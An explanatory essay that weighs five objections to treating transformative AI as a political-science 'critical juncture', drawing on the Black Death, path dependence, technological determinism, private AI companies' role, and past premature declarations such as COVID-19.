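# Objections to treating transformative AI as a critical juncture

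## What a critical juncture is and how the idea has been applied to AI

A critical juncture is a relatively short period in which choices are unusually likely to set an institution on a long-lasting path. An institution here means anything that structures what people and governments do, such as a rule, a policy, an organisation or a political regime. The concept of a critical juncture belongs to historical institutionalism, the school of political science that explains institutions by the timing and order of past events. In 1967, Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan traced the party systems of Western Europe to three "crucial junctures" in each nation's history. In 1991, Ruth Berins Collier and David Collier built a larger framework around the idea in a study of how Latin American states brought organised labour into politics.

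Some writers now apply the idea to transformative AI, meaning AI that would have effects on society comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. Whether they are right depends partly on AI and partly on the definition of a critical juncture, which scholars who use the term disagree about.

### The Black Death

The standard illustration comes from *Why Nations Fail* (2012), by the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson. In their account, the plague reached the Black Sea in 1346 and killed about half the people wherever it struck. Most Europeans at the time were peasants who owed their lords unpaid labour and could not move away without permission. The plague made peasants scarce, and the survivors realised it. At Eynsham Abbey in England, where scarcely two tenants remained, they told the abbot that they would leave unless he made a new agreement with them,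 and he did.

The English government tried to stop this with the Statute of Labourers of 1351, which set wages at their pre-plague level and threatened workers with prison if they left an employer without permission. After the Peasants' Revolt of 1381, the government gave up enforcing the statute, labour services dwindled, and wages rose.

In Eastern Europe the plague killed a similar share of the population and made labour just as scarce, but the lords there took over more land and gained more control over the people working it, especially after 1500, when Western Europe began buying Eastern grain in large quantities. Historians call this increase in control the Second Serfdom. A worker in Mecklenburg owed a few days of unpaid labour a year in 1500, one day a week by 1550, and three days a week by 1600.

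Acemoglu and Robinson attribute this difference to antecedent conditions, meaning conditions that already differed before the juncture. Eastern lords were a little better organised, with slightly more rights and larger holdings, and Eastern towns were smaller and weaker. These differences didn't matter much in 1346, but the shock made them important.

Choice explains very little in this story. The statute shows that English lords wanted the same thing as Eastern lords and tried to get it by law, but they couldn't.

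### The definition and its parts

In *The Study of Critical Junctures*, Capoccia and Kelemen (2007) complained that most scholars used the term rather casually, and they proposed a stricter definition centred on choice. By their definition, a critical juncture is a fairly short time during which people's decisions are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome a researcher wants to explain.

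"Short" means short compared with what follows, so a decade can be a juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one a year later. "More likely than usual" means more likely than either before or afterwards. During a juncture, the economic, cultural and organisational constraints that normally limit decision-makers loosen, so they have more options and their choice has larger consequences. The constraints then tighten again, and that choice limits what anyone can do next. The lasting outcome is the juncture's legacy.

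Capoccia and Kelemen also insist that a juncture be critical for a particular institution. A period that transforms a country's party system may not change its type of regime, and many institutions survive famous upheavals unchanged. On this definition, the claim that AI is a critical juncture is incomplete unless it names an institution, such as copyright law or the way an army gives orders.

When a sudden change follows decades of building pressure, Capoccia and Kelemen call it a tipping point rather than a critical juncture, because the outcome had been growing steadily more probable and no brief moment of choice decided it.

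A legacy lasts because of path dependence, the process by which an early choice makes later departures from it increasingly difficult. The economist Brian Arthur illustrated it with an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side gets far enough ahead, perhaps by luck, driving on the other becomes a worse and worse idea, and eventually everybody uses the same side. Laws and organisations can settle in a similar way. People learn skills and build organisations to suit the rules they expect to live under, which makes those rules harder to replace. The process stalls where nobody expects the rules to last, and Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo have argued that this is the situation in much of the developing world.

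Capoccia and Kelemen accept the mechanism but think the island example leaves out power. Drivers' preferences had very little to do with how keep-right driving actually spread in Europe. Paris adopted an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's armies then took it to the Netherlands, Germany, Poland and elsewhere.

A juncture can also end with the status quo restored. Capoccia and Kelemen call this a near miss when major change was possible and seriously considered but narrowly failed to happen. Capoccia's work on Europe between the world wars includes democracies that came close to breakdown but survived, in part because of their leaders' decisions. Anyone who studied only the collapses would learn less about why democracies collapse. But if a juncture can leave no visible change behind, a claim that one occurred is hard to disprove. Researchers therefore have to show which alternatives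 were available at the time, who had the power to choose them, and how close each came to happening.

### Three versions of the theory

Capoccia's later survey of the field, *Critical Junctures*, sorts scholars by what they think decides the outcome. These differences matter because the objections to calling transformative AI a critical juncture are stronger against some versions of the claim than others.

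In one version, antecedent conditions largely determine the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson take this view, as do Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, who argue that earlier differences between countries combine with people's actions during the juncture to produce the result. Collier and Collier's *Critical Junctures and Historical Legacies* (1991) also starts from antecedent conditions, but allows that leaders have considerable discretion in some junctures and hardly any in others.

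In *Understanding Prosperity and Poverty*, the closing chapter of their book, Acemoglu and Robinson explicitly reject historical determinism. They argue that societies drift apart slowly, as isolated populations of animals do, and that small differences appear, disappear and reappear without consequence until a shock arrives. When Atlantic trade took off, the English Crown happened to control less of its country's overseas commerce than the French and Spanish crowns did of theirs. In England the profits therefore went to the monarchy's opponents, which had large effects later. Acemoglu and Robinson admit that hardly anyone in the fifteenth century would have expected the breakthrough to happen in Britain, and that a theory built on small differences and contingency has limited predictive power.

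Another version, held by Capoccia and Kelemen and by James Mahoney, gives the deciding role to powerful actors. Mahoney, who studied Central America, defined junctures as points at which people adopt one of several available options, after which reversing course gets progressively harder. Thomas Ertman's account of the British Reform Act of 1832 shows the appeal of this view. Demand for parliamentary reform had existed since the middle of the eighteenth century, rising in bad times and falling in good ones, but for decades it produced no reform. Long-standing background conditions cannot explain why reform came when it did. Ertman relies on decisions by a few politicians, especially Peel and Wellington.

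The remaining version focuses on ideas. Mark Blyth argues that whoever persuades the public what kind of crisis it faces also gets to say which new institutions will solve it.

*What is a Critical Juncture?* (Soifer 2009) distinguishes permissive conditions, which loosen the constraints on what people can do, from productive conditions, which make cases diverge once those constraints have loosened. In the plague story, the sudden shortage of labour looks permissive and the balance of strength between lords and peasants looks productive. Much writing about AI establishes, at best, that permissive conditions are about to arise, but not what outcomes will follow or whether they will last.

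### Applications to AI

Nagar and Eaves (2026), two researchers at University College London, apply the idea to AI most directly. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* starts from the Black Death. They write that if models keep improving as they have over the past three years, AI "will certainly present another critical juncture", and they give four reasons to expect institutions around the world to diverge.

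- AI touches many sectors and changes each one differently. Software engineering may change more than medicine, for example, and governments will adapt according to which sectors they depend on.
- The technology moves faster than the law, so old legal differences shape the response. Nagar and Eaves cite a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of software task AI can complete was doubling every seven months. They also cite a 2024 study of deepfakes, in which American platforms took down fakes that people reported as copyright infringement and left up those reported as violations of privacy, because only copyright had a specific law behind it. China had passed rules against deepfakes in 2022.
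- Access is very unequal. The United States and China hold over 80 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people are not even online.
- Governments disagree about what AI is. Few of them doubted in 2020 that COVID-19 was an infectious disease. With AI, the United Arab Emirates saw a route to industrialisation and appointed an AI minister, while Britain worried about large-scale harm and set up an institute to test models.

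They conclude from this that institutions will generally diverge more when capabilities develop faster and are more concentrated. If progress were slow and spread quickly across the world, governments would have time to learn from each other, and the result would look more like the response to the internet.

Nagar and Eaves mostly use the antecedent-conditions version, with some of the ideas version in their fourth reason. They depart from Acemoglu and Robinson in two important ways. First, they write that Eastern lords capped workers' pay "while Western lords did not", which makes the outcome sound like a difference in policy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the English did try to cap pay, and failed. Second, the shocks differ. The plague is a good test of what institutions do because it hit East and West about equally hard, so differences in mortality cannot explain what came later.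 AI, according to Nagar and Eaves' own third reason, affects countries very unequally. If American and Kenyan institutions end up far apart, the cause may be that one country got much more AI than the other, rather than small prior differences in their institutions. The divergence could still be enormous and bad. An AI minister and a testing institute are also not yet a legacy, because both are only a few years old and another government could abolish them.

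Acemoglu himself is more guarded. In the abstract of his *Nobel Lecture* (2025), he suggests "some parallels" between earlier disruptive periods, such as the onset of European colonialism, and present decisions about AI, but does not call AI a critical juncture.

The philosopher William MacAskill does not use the term either, but he makes a far bolder claim about legacies. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he argues against the view that, extinction aside, the effects of anything done today will eventually wash out. History seems to support that view, since regimes and values have always come and gone, but MacAskill replies that past rulers lacked the means to prevent this. They died, they could not fix the values of the next generation, and they could not build institutions that would reliably pursue their aims after their deaths. Artificial general intelligence (AGI),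 roughly AI that can do whatever a human mind can, might remove all of those limits.

MacAskill's main example, which he takes from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is a dominant world power that writes a constitution and trains an AGI whose goal is to enforce it. It gives the AGI the means to do so, for instance by building every military and police robot to obey the constitution. It stores copies of the AGI in several places so that no accident can destroy them all, and it periodically reloads the original to check that later versions still have the same goal. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to rule on the American constitution. He argues that such an arrangement could last indefinitely.

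The rulers would not need all of this technology on the first day. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to make itself secure for twenty more, then forty, and so on, which MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". If each step had a 90 percent chance of success, ten steps in a row would succeed only about 35 percent of the time, but they would cover more than ten thousand years. For rule to have any chance of lasting forever, the risk of failure would have to shrink fast enough from step to step.

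Of the three versions, this is closest to the one about powerful actors, since the outcome depends on who holds power at the time and what they decide to entrench. But MacAskill's constitution lasts because machines enforce it, whether or not it suits anybody, while Arthur's drivers keep to their side of the road because it suits them. The historical record of path dependence is therefore weak evidence both for and against MacAskill's claim. His claim depends on whether people can build such a system at all, and in particular whether they can give an AGI a complicated goal and keep that goal from changing. MacAskill is not confident that any of this will happen. In a summary of the paper, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he puts the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly improving AI) starts within ten years at over one in three.

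*AI as a Constitutional Moment*, a sequence of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the related claim that AI brings a moment in which people must renegotiate the fundamental structures of society. Its reasons are that AI's effects will be broad and fast, and that rulers may no longer need millions of other people to carry out their orders, a need that now limits what they can do. The sequence doesn't use the term "critical juncture", although Capoccia and Kelemen count work on constitutional moments in American law among the uses of the concept. Its claim mainly resembles the ideas version, because people would also renegotiate their notions of what it is to live well together. But the sequence allows a constitutional moment to last for decades or even centuries, which is hard to reconcile with a critical juncture being "relatively short". Its claim that people "must renegotiate"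 is also advice, whereas a critical juncture is supposed to be an explanation.

### The five objections

Critics can object to the claim that transformative AI is a critical juncture on five grounds.

1. Nobody can recognise a critical juncture in advance, because the legacy that makes it critical has not happened yet.
2. The idea treats technology as destiny and inflates urgency, pushing people into decisions that could wait.
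3. AI changes society continuously, through many small steps, so there is no short period to single out.
4. Private companies develop the most capable AI, and scholars built their models of critical junctures around states.
5. The claim serves the people who make it, who stand to gain money, attention or authority if others believe them.

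## Theoretical arguments about technological determinism and private companies

Two of these objections are about who or what determines the outcome. The first is that the idea of a critical juncture assumes technology does, which would leave people little to choose. The second is that private companies make the important choices, and they may not be the sort of decision-maker that political scientists had in mind.

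### The charge of determinism

Strong technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates social change. In the weak form, society also influences technology, but technical momentum still matters most. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) takes both definitions from "On Technological Determinism" (2015), by the political scientist Allan Dafoe.

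One objection to treating transformative AI as a critical juncture like the plague is that people decide whether to build AI and what kind to build. Nobody in Europe chose when the plague would arrive or what it would do to the people who caught it, so they could choose only how to respond. If AI is the same sort of shock, its timing and content are also given, and again people can choose only the response. A government that accepts this will ask how to prepare for AI, but not whether anyone should build this kind of AI in the first place. It will also feel rushed, because if nobody can change when AI arrives, every month of deliberation is a month of preparation lost.

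Some American senators have reasoned in roughly this way. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, testified that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", a metaphor that Senator Cory Booker had used in an earlier hearing. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, contrasted giving society time to adjust with building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once. Leach points out that somebody builds the system in both scenarios. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, said he didn't think a pause in development was going to happen.

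Blumenthal may just have been making a good prediction. He compared the industry to a gold rush, and a person can doubt that prospectors will stop digging without being a technological determinist. But his view had much the same effect on policy as determinism would. He thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, and according to Leach he would not consider a law to slow it down.

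People outside industry and its allies also tend to talk as if AI's path were already settled. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) finds this tendency in groups that agree on little else: those who fear that AI will cause human extinction and want centralised control, accelerationists who reject regulation, and academic critics who think reform is futile.

### Which versions of the theory are determinist

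The charge of technological determinism has to be tested against the theory itself, because careless remarks in a hearing don't make a theory wrong. Whether the charge holds depends on the version of the theory.

Acemoglu and Robinson's account of critical junctures is not determinist about consequences, because it holds that a shock's effects depend on the conditions that precede it. They argue that the plague had opposite effects in Eastern and Western Europe, whereas technological determinism implies that the same technology would produce the same society everywhere. The charge of determinism does apply to their treatment of the shock itself, which they take as given. That is reasonable for a disease but much less so for a company's product. Nagar and Eaves have the same problem, since their argument assumes that models will keep improving as they have.

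The version built on decisions mostly avoids this objection, because a researcher can ask who could have decided differently about training a model as easily as about passing a law. A researcher using this version might still look only at laws, but that would be their own mistake.

Someone can object to technological determinism and still believe in critical junctures. Leach quotes the political theorist Langdon Winner, who wrote in 1980 that people have by far the most choice when a technology first appears, before equipment, investment and habit fix what they have chosen. Such a period is very nearly the definition of a critical juncture. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that University of California researchers developed in the 1950s. Large farms could afford it, and the tomato industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. An organisation representing farm workers sued university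 officials for spending public money on a machine that benefited a few private interests, and many people dismissed the machine's opponents as enemies of progress. But the harvester was not inevitable, because the university could have spent the money on something else.

### Acemoglu's reply

In his Nobel lecture, Acemoglu lists the current age of AI among the periods that he and Robinson call critical junctures, a stronger claim than the lecture's cautious abstract makes. He also denies that technology comes from outside society.

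Acemoglu imagines a graph with the welfare of the rich on one axis and the welfare of the poor on the other. A curve, which he calls the utility-technology possibilities frontier, marks the best combinations a society can reach with the technology it has or could develop. A society that invests heavily in automation, for example, moves towards a point that favours the owners of capital.

On this account, a critical juncture makes institutional choices matter more but does not determine them. In ordinary times, better institutions push the whole curve outwards a little. During a juncture, the same improvement pushes it much further because there are new technologies to exploit. A society can also respond with worse institutions, which move the curve inwards.

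Acemoglu then applies the graph to the United States since about 1980. Employers first gained bargaining power as unions weakened and governments deregulated. Companies then steered digital technology towards automation, which tilted the curve further in favour of owners, managers and highly skilled workers. He and the economist Pascual Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over the period to the uneven effects of automation. Acemoglu thinks ideology contributed, because technology leaders tended to see workers as fallible and dispensable. If companies automate jobs that people still do better than machines, the curve moves inwards and workers do especially badly. He similarly sees the belief in AGI as partly a view about whom machines ought to replace.

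The wage estimate shows that automation mattered a lot, but not that anybody could have steered technology differently. Acemoglu bases that second claim on a broader argument about bargaining power and ideas, which is plausible but much harder to measure.

A technology that managers in California have chosen still reaches a clerk in Ohio, or the government of Kenya, from outside. The comparison with the plague is therefore fairly accurate for the clerk and for Kenya, but it is a bad one for the managers and for any government with power over them.

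### Competition as a limit on choice

The historian Alex Roland, whom Jedlička cites, argues that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, has a good answer to this. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, he said that military and economic competition forces people to adopt a technology, because once one group gains an advantage from it, the others must copy that group or lose resources to it.

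His main case is Japan. The Tokugawa regime, which lasted between 200 and 250 years, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the skill disappeared. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and demonstrated his cannons. He gave the Japanese white flags to signal when they wanted a bombardment to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval followed, and Japan set out to learn everything it could about Western industry.

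This is a stronger objection to the idea of a critical juncture than the complaint about plagues. If competition eventually pushes everybody into the same arrangement, choices made during a juncture leave no legacy. But Japan's choice held for roughly two centuries, which most political scientists would call a legacy. Japan was also an island, as the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out. A country on the Asian steppe would have had to worry about invasion much sooner. Dafoe says that few cases are this clean, and that he was looking for a society that had resisted competitive pressure.

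The case of Tokugawa Japan supports a limited form of technological determinism, in which people can refuse a technology as long as their competitors can't punish them for it. The ocean helped protect Japan from foreign competitors, whereas a frontier company, a firm that develops the most capable AI models, may have rivals a few months behind.

Dafoe is also sceptical that anyone could have shifted the timing of AI much. The main ideas behind training neural networks existed long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing became cheap, so many people could experiment that somebody would have found the ideas anyway. This argument is about when a technology arrives, and it does not settle who controls it or under what rules. Dafoe does think that individuals matter in crises, which he gives as one reason he left academic life to advise DeepMind's leaders.

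### Determinism without a juncture

Abandoning the idea of critical junctures would not get rid of determinism, which Jedlička also finds in accounts of AI risk that involve no sudden break. He criticizes Jan Kulveit and colleagues' theory of gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and politics as AI replaces them in one role after another. He also criticizes Atoosa Kasirzadeh's scenario, in which many smaller harms, such as manipulation and surveillance, accumulate until society collapses.

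Jedlička objects that in both scenarios every feedback makes things worse and hardly anybody organises against the harm. He thinks real societies would notice what was happening and fight about it, which could slow, reverse or redirect the process.

This criticism is fair when applied to a forecast but less so when applied to a warning, since someone who describes what will happen if nobody resists may be trying to get people to resist. Jedlička doesn't reject determinism entirely, and he grants that it draws attention to real constraints, such as the energy AI systems need.

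His own proposal nevertheless closely resembles a critical juncture. A "social singularity" is a break in social life that occurs because people expect advanced AI, whether or not it has arrived. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and thereby make it fail. If he is right, political upheaval over AI could begin well before the technology is transformative, and people's beliefs would play much of the role that the plague played in Europe. He offers his historical examples as illustrations, so they show a possibility to look out for but don't establish that it will happen.

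### Companies as the decision-makers

Even if people do choose the direction of AI, most of those with a direct say work for private companies. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts this with the internet, which began in 1969 as ARPANET, a US Defense Department project. For two decades the government set the research agenda and the protocols, and universities built the technical foundations. Private firms entered in large numbers during the 1990s, but they built on a publicly designed base, so the state could still influence how the network worked. With AI, companies built the base themselves, and industry produced nearly 90 percent of the notable models released in 2024. Kim concludes that governments have lost both influence over the technology and the ability to see where it is going.

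The contrast is slightly overstated. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that the kind of model behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, though the state later fell behind. But Kim is right that private companies now build the models, and this seems to fit poorly with critical juncture theory, whose standard cases are party systems, labour laws and political regimes.

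Capoccia and Kelemen's definition of a critical juncture can cover decisions by private companies, because it requires powerful decision-makers but doesn't say that they must be governments. Capoccia's survey includes several decision-makers outside government. In Mark Blyth's account of the economic crisis of the 1970s, business was the decisive actor, and it persuaded other groups that fighting inflation was in their interest too. Stathis Kalyvas studied the origins of Europe's Catholic political parties, where the main actors were the Church and conservative politicians. Neither wanted such parties, but their manoeuvres against anticlerical liberals produced them as a by-product. Frontier AI companies could likewise create an arrangement that none of them would have chosen.

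Kim's description of AI fits the definition fairly well. She calls AI's endpoint "undetermined", meaning that several directions are possible and the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet. Capoccia and Kelemen would call this contingency. Kim presents it as the reason governments struggle, since they have nothing definite to govern.

Initial private control is also not necessarily permanent. *Silicon Sovereigns* recounts that the East India Company once controlled half of global trade and had its own army, but the British government dissolved it and took over its territories and troops after the Indian Rebellion of 1857. Acemoglu contrasts two cases. In medieval Venice, a few patrician families used their wealth to monopolize politics. In the United States around 1900, Standard Oil and a few other giants might have done the same, but reformers won enough power to pass antitrust laws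 and a federal income tax. For AI, Kim suggests a more modest approach than taking over companies or breaking them up, based on how governments responded to genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to demonstrate that they were safe, without trying to out-research the biotechnology firms.

Theory can therefore show that the concept fits, because companies can make the choices in a critical juncture and AI can be the subject of those choices. But it can't show that a juncture is happening, since that would require the choices to last.

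### Rules that may not last

Private companies pose a more serious problem. Levitsky and Murillo argue that path dependence stalls where nobody expects the rules to last. Their argument applies to any rule-maker who can change the rules at will, such as a company with voluntary policies. Capoccia reports that Levitsky and Murillo measure an institution's strength by how stable its rules are and how consistently they are enforced. Where an institution is weak by that measure, one struggle over the rules leads to another, and no single struggle counts as a critical juncture.

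In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. The company's leaders could clearly have sold it to everybody instead. But the restriction was hard to sustain. On 9 June, as Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, put the original model's ability to exploit software flaws about seven months ahead of the trend, so rivals would probably have caught up within a year even if Anthropic had kept the restriction. The decision would leave a legacy only if restricted early release became normal practice, with other companies adopting it and software firms organising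 their security work around it.

Company safety policies show the same weakness even more clearly, because the firm that writes a policy can also rewrite it. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This openly acknowledges the pressure Dafoe describes, and it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the safeguards. Such a policy would be more durable if someone outside the company, such as a regulator or a large customer, could effectively oppose changes to it.

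Formal authority inside the company may not be enough. OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, with no need to make money for investors. It later adopted a "capped-profit" structure to pay for computing power and staff. In November 2023 the non-profit's board dismissed Altman. According to *Silicon Sovereigns*, he was back within days and the board lost its place instead. Both the directors and the people who pressed for his return could have chosen differently.

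The White House Accord on Super Intelligence at least involves a government. Companies signed its voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Any of the six could have refused, and Trump could have asked Congress for a law instead. The outside audits are probably the commitment most likely to last. If accounting firms train specialists in AI, and insurers and customers start asking for their reports, abandoning the audits will become costly even without a law. If a company misses the deadline and nothing happens to it, the others will learn that they can ignore the next one.

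## Evidence from junctures declared while events were under way

A critical juncture must leave a lasting legacy, and nobody can tell in 2026 whether outside audits of AI companies will last. Anyone who declares a critical juncture while events are under way is therefore making a forecast. Scholars have made such forecasts about Latin America's market reforms and about COVID-19, and some are now old enough to check.

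### Latin America's market reforms

In the 2000s, graduate students at Berkeley often debated whether Latin America had just been through a new critical juncture. Governments across the region had cut back the state's role in the economy after the debt crisis of 1982, and the students wanted to know whether this had reset party politics. Taylor Boas, one of the students, doubted that anybody could tell yet, and he explains why in *Potential Mistakes, Plausible Options* (2017).

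Collier and Collier's study of organised labour covered eight countries, where the reforms it examined began, on average, in 1921. They published it seventy years later. By then, coups had brought long military rule to five of the eight countries, and the debt crisis had changed the relationship between state and society in all of them, so they had a clear end point for judging the result. Boas thinks that if they had written in the 1940s or 1950s, they would have badly misjudged the outcome in most of the countries.

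Kenneth Roberts wrote much sooner after the events he studied. In 2002 he argued that Latin America's market reforms had turned parties that once mobilised workers into something closer to the old elite parties, built around individual politicians and their patronage. This was accurate when he wrote it, but voters in much of the region then brought left-wing parties to power, and class returned to the centre of politics.

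In a 2014 book, Roberts gave a more complicated account. Party systems had stabilised where conservatives carried out the reforms against a strong left-wing opposition, as in Brazil. They had become volatile where that opposition was weak or where labour-based parties carried out the reforms themselves, as in Venezuela. Roberts described the systems as they stood when he wrote, but Boas, who admires the book, points out that right-wing victories in Argentina and Venezuela in 2015 suggested that some of the volatile systems might be stabilising.

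Boas suggests two tests that researchers can apply without waiting seventy years: whether the change was more than incremental, and whether it happened differently in different countries. Failing either test rules a period out as a critical juncture, but passing both means only that it may have been one.

AI fairly easily meets the requirement that countries differ, at least in their governments' early responses, which Nagar and Eaves describe. It is much less clear whether institutions have changed more than incrementally.

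The tests also depend on how a researcher defines a juncture. Boas follows Collier and Collier, who define it as a period of significant change, but Capoccia and Kelemen also count near misses. If Congress came within a few votes of passing a strict AI law and then dropped it, the episode would fail Boas's tests but might still be a juncture under Capoccia and Kelemen's definition.

### COVID-19

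*The COVID juncture*, an essay published in 2020 by the Barcelona research centre CIDOB, declared that "COVID-19 is an exceptional critical juncture". This was reasonable, since a third of the world's population was in lockdown at the end of March that year. The essay left the direction of change open, but it pointed to signs that market dictates were giving way to public needs. It also said that the pandemic was dispelling "populist mirages", with the United States and Brazil as the obvious warnings, but four years later American voters returned Donald Trump to the White House.

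Hogan, Howlett and Murphy (2022), in *Re-thinking the coronavirus pandemic as a policy punctuation*, wrote after 24 months of the pandemic and thought it was too soon to judge, because governments need durable coalitions to change direction and these usually take longer than a year or two to build. Their provisional verdict was that COVID-19 had mostly been a case of "path clearing", in which a crisis removes obstacles to reforms already planned or under way. Britain, for example, had planned to overhaul its rail franchises before the pandemic, and the pandemic got the delayed reform moving. Researchers found similar acceleration in the National Health Service and in European climate policy. In areas further from the emergency, the pandemic often slowed reform because governments were busy.

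If two years is too short to show that COVID-19 was a critical juncture, it is also too short to rule that out. Still, path clearing is a useful alternative to consider for AI. For example, a government that passes a long-planned privacy law during a panic about chatbots has moved faster in the direction it was already going.

Older research also suggests that shocks change less than people expect. Hogan and colleagues cite Francis Castles, who studied the effects of wars, hurricanes and coups on welfare states in 2010 and found little evidence of lasting change in the more developed ones. They also cite a 2013 study by Peter Starke and others, which found no fundamental change in four welfare states across four crises over fifty years. Starke's group proposed that people in an emergency tend to stick to what they know.

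This is a low base rate, but welfare states may be an unusually hard test because they have existed for decades and millions of people depend on them. Caleb Watney, head of public policy at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, lists cases that went the other way in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026). He points out that the United States created NASA and the defence research agency DARPA within a year of Sputnik, and that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act and the Department of Homeland Security. He chose these examples because large changes followed, so they don't show how often shocks have large effects. But they suggest that a shock can create a new agency more easily than it can transform an old programme. Most institutions for governing AI are new or don't exist yet, so the welfare-state record is a weaker guide to them.

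### Measuring a juncture

Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures of how critical a juncture was. The probability jump is how much the juncture raised the chance of the outcome, with extra weight if the outcome ended up close to certain. Temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted compared with the juncture itself. Their suggested formula multiplies the two:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

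P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture and T₁ the length of its effects. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps ancient events from automatically scoring highest. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores about 0.33 for the change in probability, while a later one that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores about 0.05, even if it came hours before the outcome and looks more dramatic.

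Germany in January 1933 has been cited as an example of a very critical juncture. In the historian Henry Ashby Turner's reconstruction, a return to full democracy was no longer possible, but a military government was, and about a dozen men had real freedom to decide. One month of decisions led to twelve years of Nazi rule, so the effects lasted 144 times as long as the juncture.

In an invented AI example, the chance of outside audits becoming normal practice rises from 20 to 70 percent between 2025 and 2027. The formula converts that rise to about 0.37. The final score then depends on how long the audits last, even though the events of 2025 to 2027 are the same in every case. The score is about 1.1 if the audits last forty years and about 0.15 if a new government scraps them after three. If they last less than two years, the score is negative, which under the formula means there was no critical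 juncture.

Capoccia and Kelemen don't want anyone to calculate such scores seriously, and the probabilities would be guesses anyway. A forecaster can at least guess the probability jump now, but temporal leverage depends on what people do in the 2030s and beyond, and nobody knows how long the juncture will last until it ends.

People at the time can also focus on the wrong decision. Capoccia and Kelemen think the European Union acquired something like a constitution less through the European Court of Justice's two landmark rulings of 1963 and 1964 than through the earlier decision to include Article 177 in the Treaty of Rome. That article let national courts refer questions to the European court. The rulings look more important because they established that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides national law. But Article 177 gave the court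 a steady supply of cases, so if the judges had not made the rulings when they did, they could have made them later. A low-level German customs official had suggested the article, and the governments that agreed to it did not foresee its effects. The equivalent decision for AI might be similarly obscure, such as a definition in an appendix to a procurement rule.

The claim that transformative AI is a critical juncture may still be true, but it is a forecast about the coming decades and warrants the same confidence as other forecasts of that kind. Researchers can already check a weaker claim, that important choices about AI are unusually open at the moment, because doing so doesn't require knowing how long the results of those choices will last.

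### What the claim does in politics

The claim that transformative AI is a critical juncture can affect what governments do this year, even if nobody can check it for decades. This worry underlies the objection that the claim inflates urgency, and Mark Blyth's ideas-based version of the theory explains how that could happen. A slump or an epidemic hurts people whether or not anybody explains it, but people also partly construct the crisis. According to CIDOB's summary of Blyth, the battle over how to explain it decides how large the change will be and which way it will go.

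Security scholars describe a similar process called securitisation, in which a politician presents something as a threat to a community's existence, and the threat then justifies urgent and exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* applies this concept to AI.

Britain may be an example. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) finds that the British government changed its approach to AI after companies released prominent generative models in late 2022 and early 2023, in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. According to EUI's *Frontier AI power and the public interest*, officials behind the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain and a parallel G7 process spoke of a historical inflection point. But the change was narrower than this language suggested. *UK AI Governance at a Crossroads* (Unver and Odusola-Stevenson, 2025) describes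 a government that still relied on existing regulators in each sector and had passed no comprehensive AI law.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) recommends that decision-makers prepare in advance to frame an AI crisis in ways that win public understanding and political support. That could prevent much confusion in an emergency, but it also means deciding how to describe a crisis before anybody knows what it is. Chatham House would limit the danger by setting the conditions for emergency powers beforehand and making them subject to democratic accountability.

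People who want opposite things also share the sense of a decisive moment. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev examined one text from each of three opposed camps and found determinism in all of them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a global "off switch" for superintelligent AI, the investor Marc Andreessen wants regulators to leave builders alone, and the Distributed AI Research Institute wants communities harmed by technology to decide what, if anything, gets built. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that all three texts depend on "a critical juncture logic", in which the future is fixed unless people take the author's preferred action.

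The sample is only three texts, all manifestos, which people generally write to call for action. Oldenburg and Papyshev don't trace how such ideas reach policymakers. But their comparison shows that "this is the decisive moment" supports a ban, deregulation and community control equally well, so anyone who uses the premise still has to argue separately for the policy.

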